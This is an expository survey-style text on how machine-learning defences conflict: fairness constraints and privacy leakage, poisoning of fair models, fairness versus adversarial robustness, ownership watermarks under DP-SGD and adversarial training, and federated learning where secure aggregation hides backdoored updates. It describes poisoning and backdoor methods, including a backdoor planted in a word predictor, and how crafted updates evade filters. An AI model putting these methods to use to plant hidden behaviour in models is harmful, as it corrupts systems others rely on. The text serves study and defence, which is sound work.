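Suppose a bank's model screens 100 loan applicants from each of two groups.

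| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 54 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
| Approved among those who would not | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 58 | 34 |

This model satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome, but it violates demographic parity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. To reach parity by raising approvals in group B, the bank would have to approve 24 more people. Only three of the people it rejected in that group would repay, so at least 21 of the new approvals would be mistakes. The error rate among group B's non-repayers would rise from 10% to at least 40%, and the model would no longer satisfy equalised odds.

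### Membership inference against small groups

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tested equalised odds on 2,500 artificial records, using half of them to train small neural networks. They divided the records into four subgroups by group and label. The smallest was 2% of the data, or about 25 training records.

They enforced the constraint with an algorithm that trains a series of models with different penalties for errors on each group, then chooses one at random for each prediction. Their black-box attacker compares the model's loss on each record with the best threshold for that record's subgroup. The table shows results before and after adding the constraint.

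| Subgroup | Share of data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, negative label | 2% | 47.8% → 81.2% | 41.6% → 53.8% | 60.7% → 68.3% |
| Minority, positive label | 18% | 85.8% → 86.6% | 85.1% → 83.8% | 52.9% → 54.2% |
| Majority, negative label | 40% | 85.1% → 81.3% | 84.6% → 80.9% | 52.1% → 51.9% |
| Majority, positive label | 40% | 89.2% → 86.8% | 89.0% → 86.4% | 52.2% → 52.1% |

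The fairness constraint raised training accuracy in the smallest subgroup by 33 points but test accuracy by only 12. The networks had too few examples to learn a general pattern, so they met the constraint largely by memorising. Chang and Shokri found that the constraint doubled how much a record's loss in this subgroup depended on whether the record was in the training data. For one especially exposed record, attack accuracy rose from 63% to 93%.

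Two other results support this explanation. A weaker constraint that covers only errors on positive labels left the smallest subgroup's training accuracy at about 47% and hardly changed attack accuracy. Adjusting the model's predictions after training reduced attack accuracy on the subgroup from 63.9% to 55.0%. But it achieved equality mainly by making the model worse for others, cutting training accuracy on the majority's negative records from 86% to 48%.

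The constraint was also less effective at equalising error rates for new people than for those in the training data. In one set of runs with the constraint, the largest difference in error rates between groups was 0.001 on the training data and 0.275 on the test data. Without the constraint, the difference on the test data was 0.430.

Decision trees trained on law-school records, with race as the protected attribute, showed an even worse trade-off. In the subgroup with the lowest training accuracy, the fairness constraint raised attack accuracy from 71.1% to 81.8% but test accuracy only from 10.8% to 11.8%. This subgroup belonged to the larger racial group, so the people a fairness constraint exposes most aren't always from a minority. Deeper trees, which can memorise more, leaked more with and without the constraint.

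### Contrary results from image classifiers

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When Fairness Meets Privacy* that fairness methods made standard membership inference less accurate. They trained one network to predict whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling, using data with a nine-to-one imbalance between the sexes. To make it fairer, they trained it on images that blended pictures of men and women.

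They also proposed an attack that compares the fair model with the original. Fairness training changes the model's confidence on many training pictures but has little effect on others, so the change helps to reveal members, the pictures used in training. The table shows the accuracy of a standard attack that uses the model's probabilities, and then the share of members that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker with access to both models uses the new versions of these attacks.

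| Face dataset | Original model | Fair model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8%; 0.6% | 53.2%; 0.2% | 60.6%; 1.2% |
| UTKFace | 58.5%; 0.9% | 52.6%; 0.7% | 60.2%; 1.7% |
| FairFace | 63.6%; 1.3% | 63.3%; 0.9% | 65.2%; 2.3% |

An attacker who has both models could attack the original alone, so the benefit of also having the fair model is the difference between the first and last columns. The fair model raises the attack's average accuracy by less than two points, but it roughly doubles the share of members identified at a low false-positive rate.

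The attacker could obtain both sets of answers by monitoring an online service over time, or by reporting its bias and waiting for the provider to correct it. As with deletion requests, the provider can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old model or publishing only labels. On CelebA, DP-SGD with ε = 0.85 cut the accuracy of the two-model attack from 60.6% to 53.4%.

Tian and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Chang and Shokri to differences between the models. They argue that the fairness constraint made decision trees more confident about their training data, while deep networks were already confident and became less so for the majority group. This fits Chang and Shokri's results on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, where the constraint on race raised the trees' training accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%. It doesn't explain their results on artificial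 data, because those came from neural networks.

Averaging probably explains part of the remaining difference. When Chang and Shokri scored each artificial record separately, the constraint raised attack accuracy by an average of 6.9 points in the smallest subgroup and lowered it by 1.5 to 2 points in the others. Weighted by subgroup size, accuracy fell by about 1.7 points overall, which is consistent with what Tian and colleagues found. Tian and colleagues' main results are averages over everyone, so they could miss a rise in a small subgroup. Running LiRA separately on each subgroup of the image data would show whether there is such a rise.

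### Inferring a sensitive attribute

Fairness constraints can also protect privacy. In the bank example with equalised odds, an attacker who guesses group A for everyone approved and group B for everyone rejected guesses correctly for 58 + 66 = 124 of the 200 applicants, or 62%. With demographic parity, approval is equally common in both groups, so the decision alone gives no information about an applicant's group.

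In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022), Aalmoes and colleagues use theory and experiments to study two training methods that enforce demographic parity. Both methods protected against attribute inference but made the models less useful.

The protection is weaker if the attacker has other information besides the decision. Suppose the bank reaches parity by approving 58 people in each group, including all 30 in group B who would repay. Of the 32 approved people who default, 28 are in group B, so an attacker who learns that an approved borrower defaulted can guess the group with 87.5% accuracy. Equalised odds prevents this particular inference because it leaves 7 of the 11 approved defaulters in group B, the same 64% share as among everyone who would default.

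Knowing the fairness constraint can also help an attacker. For example, a model might approve two people from a training set of four, with two people in each group. If an attacker knows that a particular approved person is in group A, the probability that the other is in group B is two thirds. If the attacker also knows that the model satisfies demographic parity exactly on this set, each group must have one approval, so the other person is certainly in group B. In a large dataset with an approximate constraint, the attacker would usually learn much less about any one person.

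The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Dikaios* (2022), which introduces a tool for auditing attribute privacy, reports that the risk under fairness methods applied during training is "highly variable" as group proportions change. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), Tian, Zhang and colleagues found that standard attribute inference was less effective against fair models, but that comparing the fair and original models made it more effective.

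### Poisoning a fairness constraint

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents a poisoning attack on models trained on COMPAS to satisfy equalised odds between Black and white defendants. The attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the constraint. In the weaker version, the attacker can choose which real records to add but cannot change their features or labels.

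The attacker's program repeatedly adds the record that most increases a weighted sum of the model's loss and its unfairness, then updates a stand-in model. Most of the added records came from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with a positive label. This subgroup had only about 150 clean training records, and poisoning at 10% of the clean data adds about 210.

An ordinary model can largely ignore the poisoned records, and in the experiments it got almost none of them right. A model with a fairness constraint has to equalise its error rates across races. If it can't fit the poisoned records, it can meet the constraint by making more mistakes on white defendants. The table shows the largest difference in error rates between races on clean test data, with 10% poisoning.

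| Model | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Fair, training difference at most 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Fair, training difference at most 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Fair, no training difference | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The more strictly the fairness constraint was enforced on the training data, the less fair the poisoned model was to new people. With 20% poisoning, the constrained models were also hardly more accurate than always guessing the more common label.

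These results may overstate the danger on ordinary data. To raise accuracy from about 67% to 94%, Chang and colleagues removed the hardest 40% of the records before training, then let the attacker use the removed records. Careful selection still mattered, since adding hard records at random raised the difference for the 0.01 model only to 0.13.

Gradient clipping or an outlier filter might weaken this attack, but either could also harm genuine members of the small subgroup. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents a later attack that makes models less fair while preserving their overall accuracy, but leaves tests on fairness-constrained models to future work.

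### Fairness and evasion

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied accuracy parity, which requires the same overall error rate in every group. They analysed a simple case in which a model sorts numbers into two equally common classes, which are also the groups. The numbers in one class are more spread out around their average than those in the other.

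Suppose the averages are −1 and 1, the standard deviations are 1 and 2, and an attacker can shift any number by up to 0.4. Their formulas put the decision boundary at 0.24 for the ordinary model, −0.33 for the fair one and 0.58 for the robust one, which has the lowest average error under attack. These boundaries give the following error rates.

| Model | Tight class | Spread-out class | Tight class, attacked | Spread-out class, attacked |
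|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| Fair | 25% | 25% | 39% | 32% |
| Robust | 6% | 42% | 12% | 50% |

To equalise the error rates, the fair model moves its boundary towards the centre of the tight class. This leaves many records close to the boundary, so the average error under attack rises from 31.5% to 35.8%. Tran and colleagues call the conflict between fairness and robustness "unavoidable", but their proof applies only to this kind of problem, and only when the difference between the two spreads is within a set limit.

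They found the same pattern in networks that predict ethnicity from UTKFace photographs. With a fairness penalty, the rate at which an attack overturned correct predictions was up to 9% higher. They also report that records moved closer to the decision boundary, but they estimated this distance from the difference between the model's two highest probabilities. That difference measures confidence, so the rate of overturned predictions is better evidence.

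Fair models made fewer errors under attack when they were trained with a "ramp loss", which caps the loss on any one record at 1. With an ordinary loss, a few badly misclassified records can have a very large effect on the decision boundary, and the cap limits that effect.

### Uneven robustness after adversarial training

Adversarial training can in turn make a model less fair. In the example above, the robust boundary moves towards the spread-out class, as in Bu and Zhang's private classifier. On unaltered data, the difference in error between the classes grows from 24 to 36 percentage points. Under attack, the model misclassifies 12% of the tight class and 50% of the spread-out class, the same error rate as random guessing.

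Real networks show a similar effect. Tran and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xu and others that adversarial training leads to much larger accuracy gaps between classes than ordinary training does, on both clean and altered inputs. A single figure for robust accuracy can therefore hide a class that has very little protection.

One remedy is to give more weight to the class with the higher error. In the example, counting every record of the spread-out class twice moves the best boundary between the two averages to −0.2. The error under attack then falls from 50% to 34% for the spread-out class but rises from 12% to 34% for the other, so the average error rises from 31% to 34%.

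Duddu and colleagues list ten papers that change the training objective to combine robustness to evasion with group fairness, including Xu and others (2021) and Benz and others (2021). Tran and colleagues tried a similar combination on UTKFace, using PGD training with an added penalty for differences in average loss between groups. A larger perturbation budget made the model more robust but less accurate on clean images, while a larger fairness penalty reduced the model's margin of confidence. Developers who combine the two defences should therefore measure clean and robust accuracy for each class at several settings.

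## Ownership watermarks under other defences

Training a robust or private model takes a lot of computation, so the finished model is worth stealing. Its developer may want to prove that a suspect model is a copy, but the usual methods depend on behaviour that adversarial training and DP-SGD tend to suppress.

### Three ways to prove ownership

One way to watermark a model is to plant a backdoor in it on purpose. The owner adds a small "trigger set" of unrelated pictures with random labels to the training data, so that a model for handwritten digits might learn to label a picture of a boot as a 7. To check a suspect model, the owner queries it with the trigger set and counts the matching labels. With ten classes, an unrelated model should match about 10 out of 100 random labels, and its chance of matching 97 or more is about 1 in 10^92. In the scheme that *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020)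 describes, the owner also commits cryptographically to the backdoor, which makes it harder for someone else to invent a trigger set afterwards.

With "radioactive data", the owner marks the training data itself. The owner makes tiny changes to some of the pictures, using a search much like the one for adversarial examples. A model trained on the marked pictures should then have a lower loss on them than on the clean originals:

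radioactive score = average loss on clean versions − average loss on marked versions

A score above zero suggests that someone trained the model on the marked data.

The third method, from *Dataset Inference* (2021), is a fingerprint, so it leaves the model unchanged. It assumes that the owner's training data are private, and that a model's decision boundary lies further from its training pictures than from other pictures. The owner adds growing amounts of noise to a picture in each of several random directions until the predicted label changes. The owner then trains a small second model to tell private pictures from public ones by these distances. Finally, the owner measures the same distances on the suspect model, often with only ten private pictures, and runs a statistical test. A very low p-value means that the distances differ for the private pictures, which counts as evidence of theft.

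DP-SGD should weaken a backdoor watermark, because its trigger set consists of unusual records. Adversarial training should erase radioactive marks, because they are tiny alterations to the training data. Both defences also move the decision boundary, which could disturb dataset inference.

### Six pairs of defences

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested all six combinations of these methods with DP-SGD and adversarial training. They trained over 1,000 models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, running each combination ten times. Each trigger set had 100 images: clothes for the MNIST model, digits for the Fashion-MNIST model and traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 model. For radioactive data, they marked 10% of the training images. They used an ε of 3 for DP-SGD. For adversarial training, the perturbation budget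 was a quarter of the brightness range on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 10/255 on CIFAR-10.

They called a pair a conflict if combining the two defences had any of these results:

- accuracy on clean pictures fell by more than 10 points
- accuracy on adversarial examples fell by more than 10 points
- accuracy on the trigger set fell by more than 30 points
- the radioactive score fell below 0.01
- the p-value for dataset inference rose above 0.001.

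The table compares each ownership method alone with the combination. The row for adversarial examples instead compares adversarial training alone with the combination.

| Pair | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor and DP-SGD | Trigger-set accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% | Conflict |
| Radioactive data and DP-SGD | Radioactive score | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 | No conflict |
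| Dataset inference and DP-SGD | p-value | stays below 10^−30 | stays below 10^−30 | stays below 10^−30 | No conflict |
| Backdoor and adversarial training | Trigger-set accuracy | 97% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 97% → 97% | Conflict (see next row) |
| | Accuracy on adversarial examples | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% | |
| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Radioactive score | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 | Conflict |
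| Dataset inference and adversarial training | p-value | stays below 10^−30 | stays below 10^−30 | stays below 10^−30 | No conflict |

DP-SGD damages the backdoor because clipping and noise weaken the large gradients the model needs to memorise the trigger pictures. The model has to memorise each one because their labels are random, so learning one hardly helps it learn the next. The privacy guarantee itself does not prevent this memorisation, since for 100 records and an ε of 3, group privacy allows a factor of e^300, which is too loose to rule anything out. The mark left by radioactive pictures can survive DP-SGD, even though it limits each picture's effect on the model, because the about 5,000 radioactive pictures in CIFAR-10 shift the model in the same few directions.

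Adversarial training erases the radioactive mark. It replaces every training picture with an altered version, so the model learns to ignore small alterations, including the mark.

In the backdoor experiment, the adversarially trained models still matched at least 97% of the trigger set, although Duddu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that adversarial training suppresses backdoor watermarks. The models did become less resistant to evasion. Szyller and Asokan conjecture that the trigger pictures are close to ordinary pictures inside the network, so the triggers' random labels create pockets of wrong answers that an evasion attack can reach with a small change.

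The CIFAR-10 robustness figures probably come from a weak test attack, because the 82% accuracy on adversarial examples is far above the 47% that Song and colleagues measured on new pictures with a smaller budget. A stronger attack might produce a different drop.

Adversarial training can also make a watermark easier to remove, even when the watermark looks intact on the owner's model. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023) reports that an adversarially trained model matched 98.7% of its watermark at first but only 20.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 56.8% after fine-tuning for an ordinarily trained model. Of six removal methods, four worked better against the adversarially trained model and two worked worse. Adversarial training makes a model resistant to changes in a picture, which is different from the resistance to parameter changes that a watermark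 needs.

### Weaker settings and separate training

Szyller and Asokan first looked for settings weak enough to let both defences work. With DP-SGD, they tried three values of ε, but the models never gave the assigned labels for even half of the trigger set. A larger trigger set helped but did not remove the conflict on any dataset.

Cutting the perturbation budget for adversarial training from 0.25 to 0.1 removed the conflict with backdoor watermarking on Fashion-MNIST, but left the model with little protection against larger perturbations. CIFAR-10 remained in conflict even with a smaller budget. Using a trigger set of 25 pictures improved robustness, but Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 remained in conflict. For radioactive data, marking 20% or 35% of the pictures left the score close to zero and made the model less accurate.

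They then tried to separate the two tasks by applying DP-SGD or adversarial training only to the ordinary records, and training separately on the trigger set or the marked pictures without that defence.

| Pair | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor and DP-SGD | Trigger-set accuracy | 36% → 97% | 30% → 99% | 12% → 67% |
| Backdoor and adversarial training | Accuracy on adversarial examples | 88% → 89% | 51% → 51% | 65% → 69% |
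| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Radioactive score | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

Decoupling works for DP-SGD because clipping and noise interfere with the watermark only while the model is learning the trigger set. If the model learns that set without them, it can memorise the images as usual.

Szyller and Asokan question whether a model trained with DP-SGD but watermarked through separate updates is still private. It has no privacy guarantee for the trigger pictures, but this hardly matters if they are public photographs of traffic signs. The ordinary training records keep their guarantee if the owner chooses the trigger set without looking at those records. Each watermarking update uses only the trigger pictures and parameters that DP-SGD has already protected, so it can't reveal anything more about the private data.

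With adversarial training, the problem is in the finished model. If the random labels create pockets of wrong answers, the pockets remain however the developer trained the model on those labels. Radioactive marks fail instead because adversarial training on the other 90% of the pictures probably still teaches the model to ignore small alterations, including the marks.

These conflicts are hard to avoid when different companies supply the data and the training. A developer might buy data that a vendor has secretly marked, then use a training service that plants its own watermark. If the developer also uses adversarial training, the vendor loses its mark and the model loses some robustness. Szyller and Asokan therefore argue that suppliers should say in advance which kinds of training their products don't support.

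### How much depends on the thresholds

Some of the verdicts would be the same under almost any reasonable threshold. On CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, the model matched 12 of the 100 trigger labels, and an unrelated model would do at least as well about 30% of the time. Radioactive scores between 0.000 and 0.003 are also close to no signal.

The backdoor results on the other two datasets are less clear. Under Szyller and Asokan's verification formula, an unrelated model would match at least 36 of 100 random labels about three times in a trillion, and at least 30 about once in 40 million. Both watermarks would therefore still identify the owner's exact model. They fail the test because their accuracy fell by more than 30 points. That rule is defensible because a thief's changes may weaken the watermark further, but "conflict" here means only that the safety margin is smaller.

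With DP-SGD, the radioactive data score fell by 68% on MNIST and 42% on Fashion-MNIST, but both pairs pass because the threshold is fixed at 0.01. If Szyller and Asokan had allowed a fall of only about a third, as they did for backdoors, both pairs would have been classed as conflicts.

Whether backdoors conflict with adversarial training also depends on how much accuracy a developer is willing to lose. Accuracy on adversarial examples fell by 18 points on Fashion-MNIST, 17 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on MNIST. A developer who could accept a 20-point loss would see no conflict, while one who could accept only 5 points would see a conflict on all three datasets.

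Clean accuracy is the loosest test, because the combined model is compared with the less accurate of the two defences used alone. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD alone cut accuracy from 92% to 38%. Adding radioactive data left it at 35%, which counts as no conflict even though the model misclassifies most images. For the combinations with adversarial training, the statistical test could not confirm that the accuracy loss on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 was under 10 percentage points. Szyller and Asokan accepted the result after raising the limit to 11.

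They say themselves that suitable thresholds depend on the application. A developer can learn more from the measured losses than from the verdicts.

### Watermarks outside the perturbation budget

*Elevating Defenses* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2023) proposed a watermark for adversarially trained models. The owner alters 100 ordinary training pictures with PGD, then trains the model on them as well. The perturbation budget for the watermark is larger than for adversarial training, at 0.4 versus 0.25 on MNIST and 0.3 versus 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST.

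A robust model without the watermark classified fewer than 1% of pictures correctly at the larger perturbation budgets, so classifying the watermark pictures correctly is unusual enough to identify a watermarked model. The watermark pictures also resemble those that adversarial training already uses, so they should disturb the decision boundary less than pictures of clothes would in a model that classifies digits.

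| Watermark in a robust model | Adversarial accuracy, MNIST | Adversarial accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Watermark accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 71.0% | – |
| Unrelated pictures | 88.4% | 57.8% | 100% |
| Strongly altered training pictures | 92.0% | 65.8% | 93% |

The second row confirms that ordinary backdoor watermarks reduce robustness. The new watermark cut the loss of robustness on Fashion-MNIST from 13 points to 5, which would not count as a conflict under Szyller and Asokan's threshold. Thakkar and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-10, where robustness is much harder to achieve.

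The models were also tested against theft by training copies on their answers. When the thief didn't know about the adversarial training, copies of the models with unrelated trigger pictures matched only 6% to 8% of the watermark, no better than chance, while copies of the models with the new watermark matched 54% to 56%. When the thief knew the network's design and also used adversarial training, the figures were 5% to 9% and 60% to 68%, respectively.

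The copies were poor, with 88% accuracy on MNIST and 74% on Fashion-MNIST, and the lower watermark scores only just exceed the 50% that Thakkar and colleagues require as proof. This threshold also needs testing on independently trained models, which might classify many of the watermark pictures correctly because an alteration made to fool one network may not fool another. Thakkar and colleagues cite an objection by Namba and Sakuma (2019) that watermarks made from adversarial examples can cause such models to be wrongly identified as copies.

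The new watermark was also weaker when the thief had the model itself. After the thief removed 90% of the Fashion-MNIST model's parameters, the model matched almost 30% of the new watermark, a smaller share than with unrelated trigger pictures. Fine-tuning this model damaged the new watermark more than the one with unrelated pictures. Thakkar and colleagues regard theft of the model itself as rare compared with copying through queries.

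### Fingerprints and robust copies

Dataset inference had no conflicts in Szyller and Asokan's experiments. However, the experiments tested whether owners could still recognise their own models after changing how they trained them, not whether owners could recognise a stolen model after the thief had used adversarial training on it.

In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested dataset inference against a thief who steals the private dataset and adversarially trains a new model on it with a perturbation budget of 10/255. When the test used ten private images, the p-value for the stolen model was 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the model passed as independent. The p-values for the owner's model were about 10^−21 and 10^−31. Adversarial training reduced the thief's accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

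The two experiments probably disagree because different models were robust in each. An owner with a robust model can learn what its distances look like. In the later experiment, the owner had learned the distances from an ordinary model, and adversarial training had changed them in the copy. Measuring the distances with up to four times as many steps did not solve the problem.

The fingerprint can also lead owners to accuse innocent developers. Szyller and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training pictures into two random halves and trained a separate model on each. When the owner of one half tested the other model, the p-value was about 10^−8, far below the 0.001 that Szyller and Asokan accepted as proof. The p-values in Szyller and Asokan's six-pair comparison therefore show only that the test still flags the owner's model, and a test that also flags unrelated models can look just as resistant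 to other defences.

In a simple linear model, the owner can make false accusations rarer by using more private records, but Szyller and colleagues calculated that even 10,000 records would leave a 31% chance of accusing an innocent developer. With neural networks, using more records only increased the confidence of the false accusation. The queries would also reveal every record to the suspected thief, so a hospital could hardly prove ownership this way. Cryptographic methods could hide the records, but the suspect would have to install the necessary software.

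Another kind of fingerprint uses "conferrable" adversarial examples, which are meant to fool a model and its copies but not models trained independently. This fingerprint relies on a weakness that adversarial training removes. According to Duddu and colleagues, Lukas and others found in 2021 that the fingerprint fails if either the original or the copy is robust.

### Whether a watermark endangers privacy

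A backdoor watermark is a form of deliberate poisoning, and poisoning can expose other people's records. In the CIFAR-10 attack described earlier, Tramèr and colleagues added wrongly labelled copies of a target picture, which made the correctly labelled original an outlier. The risk rose most for pictures that had seemed safe. For the 5% that were hardest to identify, four copies raised the share of members identified from 0.1% to 43%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

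There is little reason to think an ordinary watermark carries the same risk. Its trigger pictures are not copies of anyone's record, and Tramèr and colleagues found no change in the risk to records they hadn't targeted. To raise the risk for everyone, they had to poison half of the training data, and the share of members identified rose only from 9% to 16%. By comparison, a trigger set of 100 pictures is about 0.2% of CIFAR-10.

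The closest test, *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023), found that backdoors did not help the attacker. They made the target record more typical of the training data, whereas successful poisoning makes it less typical. An ordinary backdoor watermark may therefore add little privacy risk, but this is a conjecture because the test used attackers' backdoors, not ownership watermarks.

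The risk is clearer when the owner makes the watermark from real training records, as Thakkar and colleagues propose. Anyone who recognises an altered picture as part of the watermark also learns that the original was in the training data. If the pictures show patients, the owner would do better to make the watermark from public pictures.

Some methods prove ownership using what a model leaks about its training data. *Robust Membership Encoding* (2019) describes a watermark in which the owner encodes the membership of chosen records so that someone with a secret key can detect it. *Robust and Lossless Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks via Pooled Membership Inference* (2022) instead tests whether a whole group of the owner's records was in the training data, without altering the model. Differential privacy would probably weaken both methods, though a large enough group of records might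 still leave a detectable signal.

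## Hiding and filtering updates in federated learning

In the cases so far, one developer holds the training data and can inspect it. In federated learning, the data stays with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals, and a central server sees only the messages the clients send. Hiding these messages protects the clients' privacy but makes it harder for the server to find a client that is poisoning the model.

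Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round. This lets a company train a keyboard's next-word predictor without collecting what people type.

### Secure aggregation and robust aggregation

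A server can sometimes reconstruct training records from a client's update. Secure aggregation (Bonawitz and others, 2017) lets the server see only the sum of the updates. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes how clients add random masks that cancel in the total. Suppose two clients with updates 3 and 4 agree on the secret number 57. The first sends 3 + 57 = 60 and the second sends 4 − 57 = −53. The server adds these and gets the correct sum, 7. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so each masked value looks random.

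Robust aggregation defends against poisoning by replacing the average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't shift very far. Suppose nine clients send 1 and one sends −20. The mean is −1.1, so one client has reversed the direction of the change, but the median is still 1.

Krum, a rule that Blanchard and others proposed in 2017, also gives 1. It adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. With ten clients and one suspected attacker, Krum uses the seven nearest neighbours, so each honest update has a total of 0 and the malicious one has a total of 7 × 21 = 147.

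With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of −11. It can't tell which client to exclude, or whether to exclude anyone, because ten honest clients who each sent −1.1 would produce the same total. The two defences conflict because the filter needs the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

### Backdoors planted through updates

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed how much damage a hidden update can do. Their attacker fully controls one or a few clients, but not the server or anyone else's training. They made a CIFAR-10 classifier label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. They also made a word predictor trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users complete a certain sentence with a word of the attacker's choice.

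One malicious client raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in a single round. The rate then fell gradually, while accuracy on the main task stayed the same. An attacker who only poisoned the client's training data failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

Over 100 rounds, an attacker controlling 0.01% of the Reddit clients, or about eight, achieved an average success rate of 50%. For an attacker who only poisons data, the paper gives inconsistent figures, with 400 clients in the introduction and 2.5% of clients, about 2,000, in the results. By either figure, controlling the update is far more powerful than only poisoning data.

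Researchers disagree about how realistic the one-round attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it less realistic in practical systems because it assumes a stronger attacker. Lycklama and colleagues consider it highly practical because the server only needs to select a malicious client once.

Turning off secure aggregation would not solve the problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained backdoored updates to resemble honest ones. With 5 malicious clients among 100 in a round, these updates passed a filter as normal and the backdoor still worked half the time. Krum even helped the attacker, because it adopts a single client's model instead of averaging them all. Secure aggregation therefore prevents the server from using a filter that a careful attacker might have evaded anyway.

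### Honest clients with unusual data

Suppose the −20 in the earlier example came from an honest client whose owner writes in a different language from the other nine. The median and Krum would ignore this update too. Centralised outlier removal has the same weakness, but it matters more in federated learning, which is supposed to learn from clients whose data differ.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested median-based aggregation on the Reddit word predictor with no attacker present. Accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%, a loss of about a sixth of the model's correct predictions. They argue that such aggregation rules discard updates from many honest clients. The result fits this explanation, but they report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether people with unusual writing lost the most.

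*FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes a less drastic filter. In each flagged client's update, it replaces only the layers where the backdoor signal is concentrated. The replacements come from a similar trusted client. An honest client flagged by mistake would therefore keep some influence, though not in the replaced layers.

### Privacy noise and malicious clients

Clients that don't trust the server can also apply differential privacy themselves, by clipping their gradients and adding noise before they send an update. The server can then look at individual updates and filter them, but the noise makes the honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious one stands out less.

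The scatter grows with the size of the model, because every parameter receives its own noise:

typical length of the noise = noise per parameter × √(number of parameters)

Suppose the true update has length 1 and the noise is 0.01 per parameter. In a model with 100 parameters, the noise has length 0.1 and the honest updates stay close together. In a model with a million parameters, the noise has length 10, so the honest updates are further from one another than from an update of zero.

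Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analysed this conflict for a server that follows the rules but tries to learn the clients' data. Known proofs that a filter works require the honest updates to be similar enough:

spread of honest updates ÷ length of the true gradient ≤ k

The limit k depends on the filter and the share of malicious clients. For MDA, a filter that averages the most tightly clustered group of updates, k is (n − f)/(√8 × f), where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. With 5 malicious clients out of 11, k is about 0.42.

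A client can reduce the noise by computing each update from a larger batch of records, since each record then has less influence. Doubling the batch halves the noise. The scatter grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the batch must grow at the same rate to offset it. For a ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that each client would need a batch of more than 5,000 records at every step.

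One experiment tested the conflict on a phishing-detection model with only 69 parameters, using the MDA filter with 5 malicious clients out of 11. With batches of 50, the model trained well with either the noise or the attack alone, but the filter protected it noticeably less when both were present. With batches of 500, the two defences worked together. With batches of 10, the noise badly disrupted training even without an attack.

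These results don't prove that the two defences are incompatible. The condition on the spread is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter might still work when the condition fails. Guerraoui and colleagues call the problem an antagonism, not a strict impossibility. They also set the privacy limit for each training step, not for the whole run.

Four of the same researchers later helped to produce a more precise answer. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, again assume a curious but obedient server, with fewer than half the clients malicious, but they set the privacy limit for the whole training run. They proved that in the worst case the training error can't fall below roughly

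d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

d is the number of parameters, m is the number of records per client, and G measures how much the honest clients' data differ. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the error from protecting privacy alone, and the last is the error from resisting malicious clients alone. The middle term is the extra error from doing both.

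Dividing the middle term by the first gives f/d. With 10 malicious clients and a million parameters, the extra term is only about a hundred-thousandth of the privacy term. This is much more encouraging than the 2021 result, although the privacy term still grows with the size of the model.

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm that comes close to this minimum, but only for losses with a simple bowl shape, which those of neural networks generally don't have. Its filter compares every group of n − f clients. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, there are about 17 trillion such groups. They tested the algorithm on a 69-parameter phishing model with 3 malicious clients out of 7. Under four attacks, accuracy was around 80% with ε = 1.14 or 0.32, and around 75% with ε = 0.19.

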